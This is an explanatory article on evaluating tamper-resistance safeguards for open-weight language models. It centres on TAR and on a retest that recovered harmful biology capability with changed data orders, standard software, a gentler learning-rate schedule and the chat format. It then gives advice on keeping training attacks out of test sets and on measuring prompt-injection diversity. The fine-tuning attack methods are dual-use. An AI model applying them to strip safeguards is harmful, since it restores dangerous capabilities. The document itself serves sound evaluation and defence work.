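One experiment by TAR's developers works like a leave-one-family-out test. An attack that fine-tuned on harmless data and then on biology data had broken early versions of TAR, so the developers added a short form of it to the training. The attack recovered 58.7 percent accuracy against TAR trained without the short form and 29.7 percent with it. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. The two test attacks of this type account for only about 2.2 points of that drop, so the addition also helped against other attacks. Still, the published average includes attacks that the developers had trained against, so 58.7 percent is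 the better guide to how well a new attack might do.

### What changed when others ran the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR, whose developers still claimed at the time that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 attacks. The retest stayed within TAR's threat model and changed small details.

| Change | Result |
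|---|---|
| Five runs of each of three original attacks, with the data in a different random order each time | The best run of each recovered over 60% accuracy; the original paper had reported about 45% for one and no recovery for two |
| Standard fine-tuning software in place of the developers' own | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| A gentler learning-rate schedule | An attack that had sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
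| The model's usual chat format around each question (first release of TAR) | Over 45% accuracy without any fine-tuning |

The third change, making the attack's first steps smaller, came from examining how TAR worked. In the original attacks, the first few training steps produced very large gradients that damaged the model. Smaller steps avoided most of this damage. TAR had made one way of starting the attack fail, much as some image defenses stop an attack by disrupting its gradients.

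Tamirisa and colleagues later traced the effect of random data order to a software fault. A library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks, which were meant to be new, used only data orders that had also occurred in training. They corrected the fault and now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, reporting stable results across several orders at 500 steps but not at 1,000. The attacks in the retest ran for 1,000 steps, so they don't directly refute the narrower claim.

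The developers also fixed the problem with the chat format, but Qi and colleagues found that the new version often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. A safeguard that damages the model this much can look robust partly because the model has few capabilities left for an attack to recover.

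Later work has widened the range of attacks and tested defenses at more points during an attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both susceptible to simple attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal states with fewer resources. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout a fine-tuning attack, since testing only at the end can miss the point at which the safeguard failed.

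The other approach is to avoid training on attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous material out of the data before the model trains on it, so the safeguard has no training attacks to overfit. It must still withstand an attacker who supplies the missing material. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in that study cost about $200. At that price, few determined attackers would stop at 500 or 1,000 steps, though larger models cost more per step and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size.

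### Keeping the training attacker away from the test

Before training begins, a developer should decide which attacks to train the defense on and which to reserve for testing it. The developer should split the attacks by mechanism, as in the hold-out tests described earlier. The split should also cover software and random seeds, as the case of TAR shows.

At least one attack team should take no part in building the defense. The team needs full knowledge of the finished design, but the developers shouldn't see its attacks until the score is final. Once the developers use an attack to patch the defense, that attack is training data. They can still use it to check whether the patch works, but they need new attacks to support a new claim of general robustness. If a small group can't spare a separate team, it can ask another group to run the test. Alternatively, it can run an automated search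 from scratch against the finished defense, using a different attacker model from the one used in training.

Holding back known attacks from training may leave users less protected, so developers can train the released version on all of them, provided that they publish the score of a version that hadn't seen the test attacks and say which version was scored.

Papers should report the number of techniques in the training set alongside the number of prompts. A plain count of techniques can mislead if nearly all the prompts use one of them. If technique $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the prompts, a better figure is the effective number

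$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

In a hypothetical set of 7,000 injections, one trick supplies 90 percent and ten others supply 1 percent each. The effective number of tricks is $1/0.811$, or about 1.2. A set of 4,000 injections spread evenly over eight tricks has an effective number of 8.

As with attack families, the figure depends on where someone draws the boundaries between categories. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an attack program that reports how varied its techniques are, notes that most earlier programs optimized only success and the number of queries. It also finds that existing lists of techniques overlap too much to measure coverage. Researchers should therefore publish their categories and have people check a sample of the labels.

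Buyers can ask vendors for the same information. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Help Net Security suggests asking how many distinct techniques the vendor's tests covered, how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the hardened agent still finished its job. A buyer should also ask whether the people who ran those tests supplied any of the training attacks.
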